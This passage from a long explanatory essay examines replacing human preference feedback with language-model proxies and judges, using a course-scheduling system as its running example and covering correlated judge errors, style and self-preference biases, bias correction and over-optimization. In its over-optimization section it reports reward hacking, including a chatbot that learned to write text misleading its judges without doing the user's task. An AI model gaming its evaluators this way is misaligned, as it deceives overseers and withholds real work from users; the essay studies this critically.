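Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because models that answer correctly are all marked wrong when the key is wrong. On a second dataset, which compares answers for safety, the same three models averaged 71% accuracy and their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

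Those last figures are close to the course proxy's accuracy, so we can use them to estimate how accurate two proxies would be when they agree. If each is right 72% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 60% of queries and are right on 87% of those. If their errors have a correlation of 0.60, they agree on 84% of queries but are right on only 76% of those, hardly better than one proxy alone.

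Small open models made different mistakes from the frontier models, with an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five of them to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But many of the votes that weak judges add are wrong. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without the small models.

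In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The panel provided about as much information as two independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model and roughly 94% for a panel with independent errors. On items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

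Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern across more than 350 models. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. A comparison query has only one wrong answer, so two proxies that are wrong on the same query always agree.

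### Length, style and familiar text

Some of these shared errors come from how an option is presented. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people comparing short stories preferred those by reasoning models 55.2% of the time, while a model judge chose them in 59 of 60 pairs. The judge's choices were partly associated with surface style. The human readers often disagreed with each other, while the judge gave nearly the same verdict every time. A proxy with so strong a bias would give similar answers for readers who want different things.

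*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76 across models before any correction. Bias toward longer answers also varied by model family, so a correction that suits one company's models may not suit another's.

Correcting for length can also make a judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a test on article summaries in which people tended to score longer summaries higher. Removing the judge's preference for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction helped only where people did not share that preference.

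The course experiments avoided this problem because each option was a list of five course numbers. If a school added catalog descriptions, they would differ in length and polish, and a proxy might then favor courses whose professors write well. Some students might reasonably favor those courses too, so the school would need students' own answers to find out whether the proxy's preference is a bias.

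Models also tend to favor text from related models, although this is hard to measure. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the support when a Qwen model judged and 54.4% on average when the other families did. Models in all four families favored answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

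Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same family's answers and found that Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points towards their own family. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have misleadingly shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

Familiarity may explain much of this. Judges could predict text from their own model family more easily, and accounting for that reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

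The evidence that models favor their own text is weaker than it once seemed. A model may pick its own bad answer because it finds the question hard. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind the course proxy, gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning. Subtracting the chance it gave other models' inferior answers left 6.8 percentage points. About half of the earlier findings they rechecked lost statistical significance.

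Some self-preference remained, and on that dataset it was larger for bigger Qwen models, reaching 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. *Play Favorites* (2025), which used a different method to control for quality, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality deserved.

### How choosing queries can expose a bias

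A school might test a proxy by having a student answer some random queries and comparing the student's answers with the proxy's. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a proxy that passes this test can still mislead a learner that chooses its own queries.

Suppose half of the queries compare a schedule that leaves Friday free with one that has no free day, and the other half do the same for Monday. The student picks the free day 60% of the time in both cases. Her proxy picks it 70% of the time for Fridays and 50% of the time for Mondays, so its bias is +0.1 on one kind of query and −0.1 on the other. Averaged over random queries, the proxy picks the free day 60% of the time, as she does, so the test detects no bias.

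If the acquisition function then selects Friday queries 80% of the time, the proxy picks the free day on 66% of the selected queries (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%). The biases no longer cancel, leaving a net bias of +0.06. A learner with a single weight for free days would estimate that weight as 0.66 instead of 0.41.

Du and colleagues express the change as

bias on selected queries = bias on random queries + average of (w − 1) × δ × x

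The average is taken over random queries. For each query, δ is the proxy's probability of picking the first option minus the student's, x is the difference between the two options on some feature, and w is the rate at which the rule selects that query divided by the rate under random sampling. In the example, the first option always has the free day and the second never does, so x is 1. Friday queries have a w of 1.6 and contribute 0.6 × 0.1. Monday queries have a w of 0.4 and contribute −0.6 × −0.1. Both products are 0.06, so the average is also 0.06.

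A stricter test would check whether the proxy's stated probabilities match the student's choices at every level of confidence. Du and colleagues point out that this isn't enough either, because its results describe only the queries sampled.

### Separating the student's preference from the proxy's bias

Their remedy is to estimate the bias at the same time as the preference. People's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the proxy's answers follow the same model with an extra term:

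P(proxy prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B) + d(A, B))))

Here d(A, B) is the proxy's deviation on that pair. The position-bias term in an earlier section is a simple case in which the deviation is the same whenever A comes first. Human answers depend only on u, while the proxy's answers depend on both u and d, so fitting both sets together can separate u from d.

How well this works depends on the choice of queries. Suppose every query is about Fridays and the proxy often picks the free day. The student may like free days, or the proxy may overrate Fridays, and more Friday queries would not distinguish the two explanations. If half the queries are about Mondays, and the proxy is known to be biased in opposite directions on the two days by some unknown amount, the bias cancels out.

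With all answers treated as equally noisy, the share of the proxy's information that is still usable in this example is

1 − (share of Friday queries − share of Monday queries)²

An even split keeps all of the information, and an 80–20 split keeps 64%. With only Friday queries, no information is left, so the learner would have to rely on the student's own answers.

Du and colleagues' method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), selects the set of pairs that leaves the most usable information after this adjustment. It also gives more weight to the preferences that would change the system's final behavior if the learner got them wrong. To isolate the effect of the adjustment, they compared NAOD with a matched design that ignores the bias when selecting pairs but still models it afterwards.

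### The test on Chatbot Arena

The main experiment used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Du and colleagues tested 17 judges, all fairly old open models, with 15 budgets ranging from 32 to 512 new human answers and from 256 to 1,024 judge answers. They repeated everything on 15 random splits of the data.

Their main measure was regret, which is how much worse a chatbot would do if it followed the learned preferences instead of a reference fitted to a separate set of human choices:

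| Method | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| New human answers only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| No new answers | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Matched design | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than the matched design's. Choosing the pairs whose answers were hardest to predict did worse than collecting no new answers, and much worse than choosing at random. This rule does not separate useful queries from near-ties, so its poor result fits the argument for information gain.

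The method that used only the new human answers came last, probably because there were only 32 of them and nothing in the update kept them from having too much influence. Every other method that collected new judge answers also used these human answers, so the result doesn't mean they were useless.

The methods correctly predicted nearly the same share of human choices. NAOD was 0.06 points ahead of the matched design and 0.05 ahead of random pairs. A better estimate of a preference changes accuracy only when it changes the predicted winner, so regret can fall a lot while accuracy stays almost the same. Still, the gain is modest for anyone who mainly wants to know which option a person will choose.

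D-optimal design, a classical method that aims to maximize information about all the weights together, performed almost as well as NAOD. With 1,024 judge answers and either of the two largest human budgets, it did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. NAOD's advantage over the matched design also shrank as the number of judge answers grew.

The budgets don't include the 8,575 past comparisons, with both human and judge answers, that the researchers first used to learn the judges' biases. In a separate simulation with 960 new judge answers, NAOD did worse than the matched design with 240 past examples, about the same with 960, and better with 1,920. A method designed to avoid a bias can make results worse if it relies on a wrong estimate of that bias.

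No student will supply hundreds of past answers. A school could pool answers from many students to learn the biases their proxies share, such as overrating free Fridays, but this would not reveal an error in only one student's proxy, such as a misread overlap. Du and colleagues also choose all their pairs before seeing any new answers, whereas the course learner chooses one pair at a time.

### Correcting an average with a few human answers

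A simpler approach, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't try to describe the bias. It measures the bias on a small random sample and subtracts it:

corrected rate = proxy's rate on all queries + (student's rate − proxy's rate) on the checked queries

Suppose a proxy picks the schedule with a free day on 60% of 2,000 queries. The student answers a random 100 of them and picks the free day on 50. The proxy had picked it on 58 of the same 100, so its rate was 8 points too high on that sample. The corrected rate for all 2,000 queries is 60 − 8, or 52%.

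The correction removes the bias on average but adds noise. If the student and the proxy disagreed on 28 of the 100 queries, the margin of error for the corrected rate is about 10.5 points. The margin for her 100 answers alone is 9.8 points, so she would have gotten a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the proxy.

A refined version gives the proxy less weight when it is less reliable, and never does worse than the human answers alone. With unlimited proxy answers, it makes each human answer worth

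1 / (1 − ρ²)

answers, where ρ is now the correlation between the student's answers and the proxy's. In this example ρ is about 0.45, and her 100 answers are worth about 125. If the proxy were right 90% of the time whichever option she preferred, and she still picked the free day half the time, ρ would be 0.8 and her 100 answers would be worth about 280.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no other unbiased method can beat this formula when each answer is one of two options and the human answers come from a random sample. They also showed that ρ² cannot exceed one half when a judge evaluates a model at least as good as itself, which is the case that interests AI companies most. The judge can therefore at most double the effective number of human labels. A company with 500 human labels could get at most the precision of 1,000, however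 many judge answers it bought.

The limit of two holds when the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but at a rate no higher than the evaluated model's true score. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more, and one that makes half as many raises the limit to four. In tests with 2024 models, GPT-4 as a judge never reached a factor of two on MT-Bench. On a general knowledge test, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model.

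A student's preferences usually don't meet that condition. The proxy in the free-day example agrees with her 72% of the time and the rate being estimated is only 50%, so the limit of two does not apply. The general formula still applies and gives 1.25. For evenly split preferences, a proxy has to be right just over 85% of the time to double the value of her answers.

High agreement can also be worthless. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer will agree with the correct labels 90% of the time without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

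All of this concerns averages, but the learner trains on individual answers. If we know only that a proxy picks free days 8 percentage points too often, we can't tell which of its 300 answers are wrong.

### Reporting what a judge found

An uncorrected average can mislead even when the judge seems fairly good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. In the free-day example, a proxy this accurate picks the free day on 90% of the queries where the student would, and on 30% of those where she wouldn't. If she picks it half the time, the proxy picks it 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of the time. The proxy overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any rate above it.

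The two rates make it possible to work backwards:

true rate = (proxy's rate + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1)

A proxy rate of 60% gives a corrected rate of 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. The 0.7 and 0.9 are estimates from a human sample, and Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the reported interval. With 100 human answers of each type, the corrected rate has a margin of about 9 points regardless of the number of proxy answers, while using the 200 human answers directly gives a margin of 7.

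They found the same thing with real judges. On Chatbot Arena data, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise result than human labels alone, although the strongest came close. GPT-4.1 mini did give a more precise result on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. When correction makes sense, they suggest first collecting about ten human labels of each type to see where the judge makes more mistakes, then collecting more labels there.

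This method stays correct if the student picks free days more often in the new queries than in the checked ones, whereas subtracting the measured bias can give a wrong result. But it assumes that the 90% and 70% stay fixed, and an acquisition function can change them. For example, a proxy that is more accurate about Mondays than Fridays becomes less accurate overall when the learner asks mostly about Fridays.

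*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) sets out a reporting standard for studies that average judges' scores. Researchers should say what they are estimating before they pick a judge, report the direction of the bias along with its uncertainty, and measure how reliable the human answers are. If they adjusted the judge on one set of data, they should confirm the result on another.

### Spending human answers across rounds

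Suppose a student agrees to answer 40 queries while her proxy answers 300. Forty answers are too few to establish how accurate the proxy is for her, because the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. The school can make better use of them by pooling some with other students' answers and using the rest for queries where her answer could change her schedule.

Each student could answer about ten random pairs before the first round. With 100 students, that makes 1,000 answers, enough to estimate average accuracy to within 3 points and to spot mistakes that many proxies make. These answers also provide the past comparisons that a method like NAOD needs. Until there are enough of them, the school should probably stick with a simpler rule.

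The school could take another 20 from the pairs that the acquisition function selects, spread over the whole run, because a check on random pairs may not apply to the pairs selected in round 250. It should draw these 20 at random from the selected pairs. If it checked only the queries on which several models disagreed, it would miss the mistakes the models share, and the measured error rate would not apply to the other queries.

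When the answers suggest a particular bias, the next few human queries can test for it directly. If the proxy seems to overrate free Fridays, the school could ask about Fridays and Mondays in equal numbers. Any resulting change to the prompt or the learner needs testing on new human answers, because it was based on the old ones and will tend to look successful on them.

The remaining ten comparisons are best saved for the end. The student could compare the learner's top schedule with its closest rivals, and with one or two schedules that rank lower only because the proxy reported an overlap. These answers directly affect which schedule she gets. The learner should give them extra weight, since 300 answers from the proxy could otherwise outweigh them.

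## What is lost when model answers replace human feedback

In the course study, simulated students ended up with better schedules even without those 40 human answers. But the simulation could not show everything a school with a working proxy would lose by skipping them, because the simulated students never competed for a seat and had no opinion about a model choosing for them.

### Getting better by the wrong standard

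After estimating what a student wants, the learner picks the schedule with the highest estimate, which tends to be one it overrates. Suppose 100 schedules are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount, typically 39 points, which is roughly the error that remained among the best schedules in the course study. The highest estimate will then be nearly 100 points too high on average. This does no harm when the schedules are equally good, but when they differ, an overrated schedule can beat a better one.

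Searching more options turns up larger errors. The course learner searches 53,130 schedules, but a company that trains a chatbot to score highly with a learner is searching almost everything the chatbot could write. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a cheap simulation of the human comparisons used in chatbot training. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it did not reproduce the effect of longer training. When the researchers trained chatbots on human comparisons, people liked the results more at first and then less as training continued. When GPT-4 both supplied the comparisons and judged the results, the decline never appeared, so anyone relying on that simulation would have concluded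 that much longer training was safe.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. On their measure of how much annotators vary, people scored 0.35 and GPT-4 scored 0.1. So they created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and reversed a random 25% of the labels. The decline came back, probably because a learner trained on noisier labels is less accurate and has more errors to exploit.

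The noise made the simulation more realistic, but it also made the labels worse for training a chatbot that people would use. Human judges compared each chatbot's answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Comparisons used in training | Answers people preferred |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels reversed | 43% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |

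GPT-4's labels produced a little over half the improvement that human labels did. Each figure has a standard error of just under 2 points, so the exact fraction is uncertain.

Judges have improved since 2023, but over-optimization persists. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of the user and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Among the judges that scored without reasoning first, the largest agreed very closely with gpt-oss-120b (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most chatbots trained against these judges eventually got the top score from them, while the same chatbots' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, so high accuracy on a fixed test does not guarantee that a judge is safe to train against.

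With judges that reasoned before scoring, the large model's scores kept rising, which made the problem seem solved, but one of the chatbots had learned to write text that misled judges without doing what the user asked. The researchers found this when they read over 100 of its answers. The same chatbot beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, so a second model may miss the same problem as the first.

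The size of the loss depends partly on how many wrong answers are available to reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts about math problems, after suppressing its reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model reasoned normally and started out 84% accurate, the gap was only about 9 points.

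Human feedback has this problem too, because the model is still trained against a learner fitted to the human answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counseling chatbot against a learner fitted to psychologists' preferences. The learner's scores kept rising, but the chatbot's score on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay." In a second experiment, with a learner fitted to people's preferences about stories, almost every story came to include the word "galactic."

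Baldo and colleagues had another model read samples during training and write penalties for habits that the learner seemed to reward. With these penalties, the final counseling score was 3.80. A model can therefore help protect human preferences from over-optimization. But replacing people with a proxy adds a source of error, because the learner may be wrong about the proxy's preferences, which may themselves differ from the user's.

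The course system is less exposed than a chatbot because it makes one choice from a fixed list of schedules, which don't change to suit the proxy. A system that wrote its own options, or ran for thousands of rounds, would need some human answers kept out of training to show when real improvement has stopped.

### Typical answers for atypical people

If a student's paragraph doesn't mention Fridays, the proxy has to guess whether she wants them free. If it always predicts the majority preference, all its errors on Friday queries affect the minority who want something else. Tired students who click at random also make errors, but those errors aren't concentrated among students with unusual tastes.

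Giving the model more information about a person helps less than one might expect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, looked more closely at the 19 studies of digital twins described earlier. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than those of the people they imitated. The researchers also tested what the personal records added:

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
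|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model given over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so answering 6 for someone who chose 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Adding hundreds of a person's own answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy. On average, a twin's answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the person it simulated. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall.

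*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, cites six studies that found the same reduced variation. It also cites evidence that the simulations may be less accurate for older people and historically disadvantaged groups.

Models can also exaggerate differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models demographic descriptions of real survey respondents. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical method using the same demographics, and the larger models did not fix either problem.

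Models can reduce variation within groups while exaggerating differences between them. Suppose a school has equal numbers of finance and marketing students, and 60% of finance students and 40% of marketing students prefer morning classes. A model given only each student's major might choose mornings for every finance student and afternoons for every marketing student. Half of its answers would favor mornings, which matches the students' overall split. But it would be wrong for 40% of students, and major would explain all of the variation in its answers, compared with 4% of the variation in the students' own.

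A more relevant description can help some groups much more than others. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySIM*, had models predict how 1,000 real people answered questions about sharing data with AI systems. These are the average accuracies of four leading models, first with no personal details and then with each person's experience of AI and attitudes to privacy:

| Privacy concern | Experience with AI | No details | With details |
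|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 33.9% | 37.3% |
| High | Medium | 33.9% | 42.4% |
| Medium | Medium | 39.9% | 41.5% |
| Low | High | 35.4% | 36.5% |
| Low | Low | 36.0% | 39.3% |

Without details about a person, the models usually answered as if for an average user and did best on people near the middle. Adding details raised accuracy by 8.5 points for worried people with medium experience, making them the easiest group to predict. The details barely helped with relaxed people who used AI a lot. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treated heavy use as a sign of willingness to share data, when many of these users were more careful.

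The course simulation could hardly have revealed this kind of error, because its courses had numbers instead of names, and a model has no stereotype of students who like Course 12. With a real catalog, the model could draw on many stereotypes about who likes which course.

### The model's own leanings

A proxy may also fill gaps with views that come from the model rather than the person. In the digital-twin studies, Peng and colleagues found that twins were more trusting than the people they simulated, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less bothered by targeted advertising. Twins also tended to give the right answer to factual questions that those people got wrong. A proxy might similarly choose the sensible schedule for a student who would rather take a class with her friends.

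A model judge's leanings can spread to models trained on its answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that preference labels alone could pass a judge's trait to the model trained on them, though the models were small and the effect was uneven.

Human labels do not remove this risk if the learner is built from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that such learners keep some of the value biases of the model they started from, even when learners built from Llama and Gemma are trained on the same preference data with the same settings. The course learner's networks start from random numbers, so a language model's biases can reach it only through the proxy's answers.

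When the same model answers for every student, a small bias can distort demand across the whole catalog. Suppose the model makes each of 1,000 students 5 percentage points more likely to request an entrepreneurship course. About 50 extra students will then compete for its seats, and someone who really wants the course may miss out even if the model reported her own preferences correctly. If the students had answered for themselves, many of their errors would have canceled out in the total.

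### Whether the answers count as hers

Even if a proxy always predicted the student's choice correctly, its answers might not count as hers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who label training data. They can extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some question, or exercise their own authority over what the system should do.

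A proxy can apply a student's paragraph to schedules she has never seen, and its answers are evidence of what she would choose. But it has no authority of its own. Her choice carries weight partly because she made it, and a prediction that she would agree to something does not mean she has agreed to it.

But no practical system requires her to approve every comparison. Even if she answered 20 queries herself, the learner would still have to infer how she ranks thousands of other schedules. The proxy's answers can more fairly be treated as hers if she wrote the description and knew how the school would use it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* makes a similar point about a version of Constitutional AI in which a representative group of people chooses the principles, so that the model extends the group's judgment rather than the designers'.

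Answering questions can also help a student find out what she wants, which fits Saracay and colleagues' point about incomplete preferences. Comparing two schedules might make her notice that one keeps her on campus until nine every Tuesday. If a proxy compares them for her, she may not notice until the term starts. But questions can also create preferences that depend on their wording, so a quick answer is not always better than a paragraph she has thought through.

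People's general statements about themselves are an imperfect guide to their choices. People who say they care about privacy, for example, often share their data anyway. In Flemings and Annavaram's tests, models usually predicted a person's answers slightly less accurately from her stated attitudes than from her experience with AI, though Gemma 4 31B did slightly better with stated attitudes.

### Wording a description to get a seat

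When course seats are scarce, students may misreport their preferences to get a better schedule. Some business schools used to assign courses through drafts or bidding, and Soumalias and colleagues note that these systems encouraged manipulation and led to poor results. No system can avoid the problem entirely without a serious drawback. Theorists have proved that if a system never rewards misreporting and never misses a change that would help some students and hurt none, it must be a "dictatorship," in which students take turns and each picks a whole schedule from what remains.

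Course Match relaxes both requirements slightly. It gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money, sets a price for each course and assigns each student the best schedule she can afford. When there are many students, each has little influence on prices and so little to gain from lying. A student who writes that she would be "devastated" to miss a course probably hurts only herself, because her proxy will choose almost any schedule that includes the course, and she may spend most of her budget on it.

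Students who are honest but cautious about which classes they can get could be a bigger problem. A student might write, "I'd love the negotiation class, but it always fills up, so accounting is fine." A proxy could easily read this as a preference for accounting, and she would then miss the negotiation class even if it had a free seat. A school could reduce this risk by asking students what they would want if every course had room.

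Other systems might reward exaggeration. If a school gave the last seat to whoever seemed to want it most, students who used strong language or wrote well would have an advantage. The course study did not test for these effects, because it removed the limits on seats and used a model to write every description from the student's true utilities.

### The case for substitution

Not everyone is willing to give feedback. Some people in the heart-transplant study gave up after about eight queries, and at least half of the students left the pair adjustments on the course form blank. If a proxy doesn't answer for these users, there may realistically be no answers at all.

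In the course simulation, a one-paragraph description raised the value of the student's schedule by 19.3%, while 20 correct answers from the student raised it by 14.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 13% to 26%, so it includes the second. The second figure also comes from the 2022 system, and Soumalias and colleagues do not report how well their newer learner would do with 20 of the student's own answers. Still, a paragraph that helps about as much as 20 correct answers is a good result, provided real students can write one as informative as the model's.

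*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback as high-noise and low-bias. A model proxy can therefore be more accurate when a person will answer only a few queries. Suppose a school wants to know how often a student prefers a free day, and the true figure is 50%. An estimate from 25 of her own answers is typically off by 10 percentage points. A proxy with a bias of 10 points does no better, no matter how many queries it answers. But if she will answer only five queries, the estimate from her answers is typically off by 22 points, and the proxy is more accurate.

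AI developers have already accepted the losses that come with replacing human feedback in much of their training. In 2023, simulated comparisons for AlpacaFarm cost $6 per 1,000, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, wrote that human or AI feedback remains the main way to train models on tasks where nobody can check the answers directly. Baldo and colleagues describe a shift away from learned preferences altogether. Programs now check answers in math and code, and developers including DeepSeek and the Kimi team use model judges to score responses to open-ended tasks against written criteria.

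Replacing human feedback with AI feedback has often worked well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* cautions that some of the gains may come from using a labeler much stronger than the model in training. Pleasing most readers is also enough for a chatbot company's summaries, but a schedule that most students would like can still be wrong for a particular student.

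### Letting the student check and overrule

The simplest safeguard is to show the student a sample of the proxy's answers. If a misreading makes the proxy wrong on 10% of queries, a random sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one of those errors, and a sample of 20 has an 88% chance. She should pick her own schedule before she sees the proxy's choice. When Zhou showed a model wrong answers and told it to redo the calculation, it accepted 72% of them, but only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. People may not behave like that model, but the student would only have to wait a few seconds to see the proxy's choice.

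A model is a poor substitute for the user in judging whether a response suits them. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that model judges often overrate responses that mention a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, without adapting to it. Users can find such responses robotic or intrusive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception and preferred subtler personalization. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models tried to predict which outputs of a research assistant its real users had disliked. Even with six examples and the same background material as the users, they did no better than always giving the most common answer.

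The student also needs a way to overrule the proxy. Correcting one answer out of 300 will barely change the learner's estimate, so the school should ask her why the answer was wrong, add the reason to her paragraph and have the proxy answer the earlier queries again. This would roughly double the cost of running the model but take her only a minute. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives a model similar material, a person's past judgments and her reasons for them. The student should also be able to reject the final schedule, but only until the school assigns the seats, because a later change could take a place from somebody else.

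A proxy could instead pass a query to the student whenever its confidence is low. This takes less of her time than checking a random sample for errors, but it only helps if the proxy's confidence is low on queries it would get wrong. Suppose it passes on 30 of 300 queries, and its own answers to those would have been right half the time. If she answers all 30 correctly, the number of wrong answers falls from 84 to about 69, which raises accuracy from 72% to 77%. Errors from a misread overlap would remain, because the proxy would answer those queries with high confidence. If the student will answer only 20 queries, a school should probably start with a random sample and use any time she has left for queries the proxy passes on.

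The school should use her answers to correct the proxy's bias rather than add them to the proxy's answers. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that correcting the model's bias with human labels works better than mixing human and model labels.

No one has tested any of these safeguards with real students and schedules. Before Wharton adopted Course Match, Budish and Kessler compared it with the old bidding system in a lab experiment. Students were happier with their schedules under Course Match and considered it fairer. Soumalias and colleagues call for similarly careful study before any school uses their proxies. That study would need limited seats and descriptions that students wrote themselves. Researchers should also ask students whether they are comfortable with a model answering for them, since a student could like her schedule and still object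 to how she got it.
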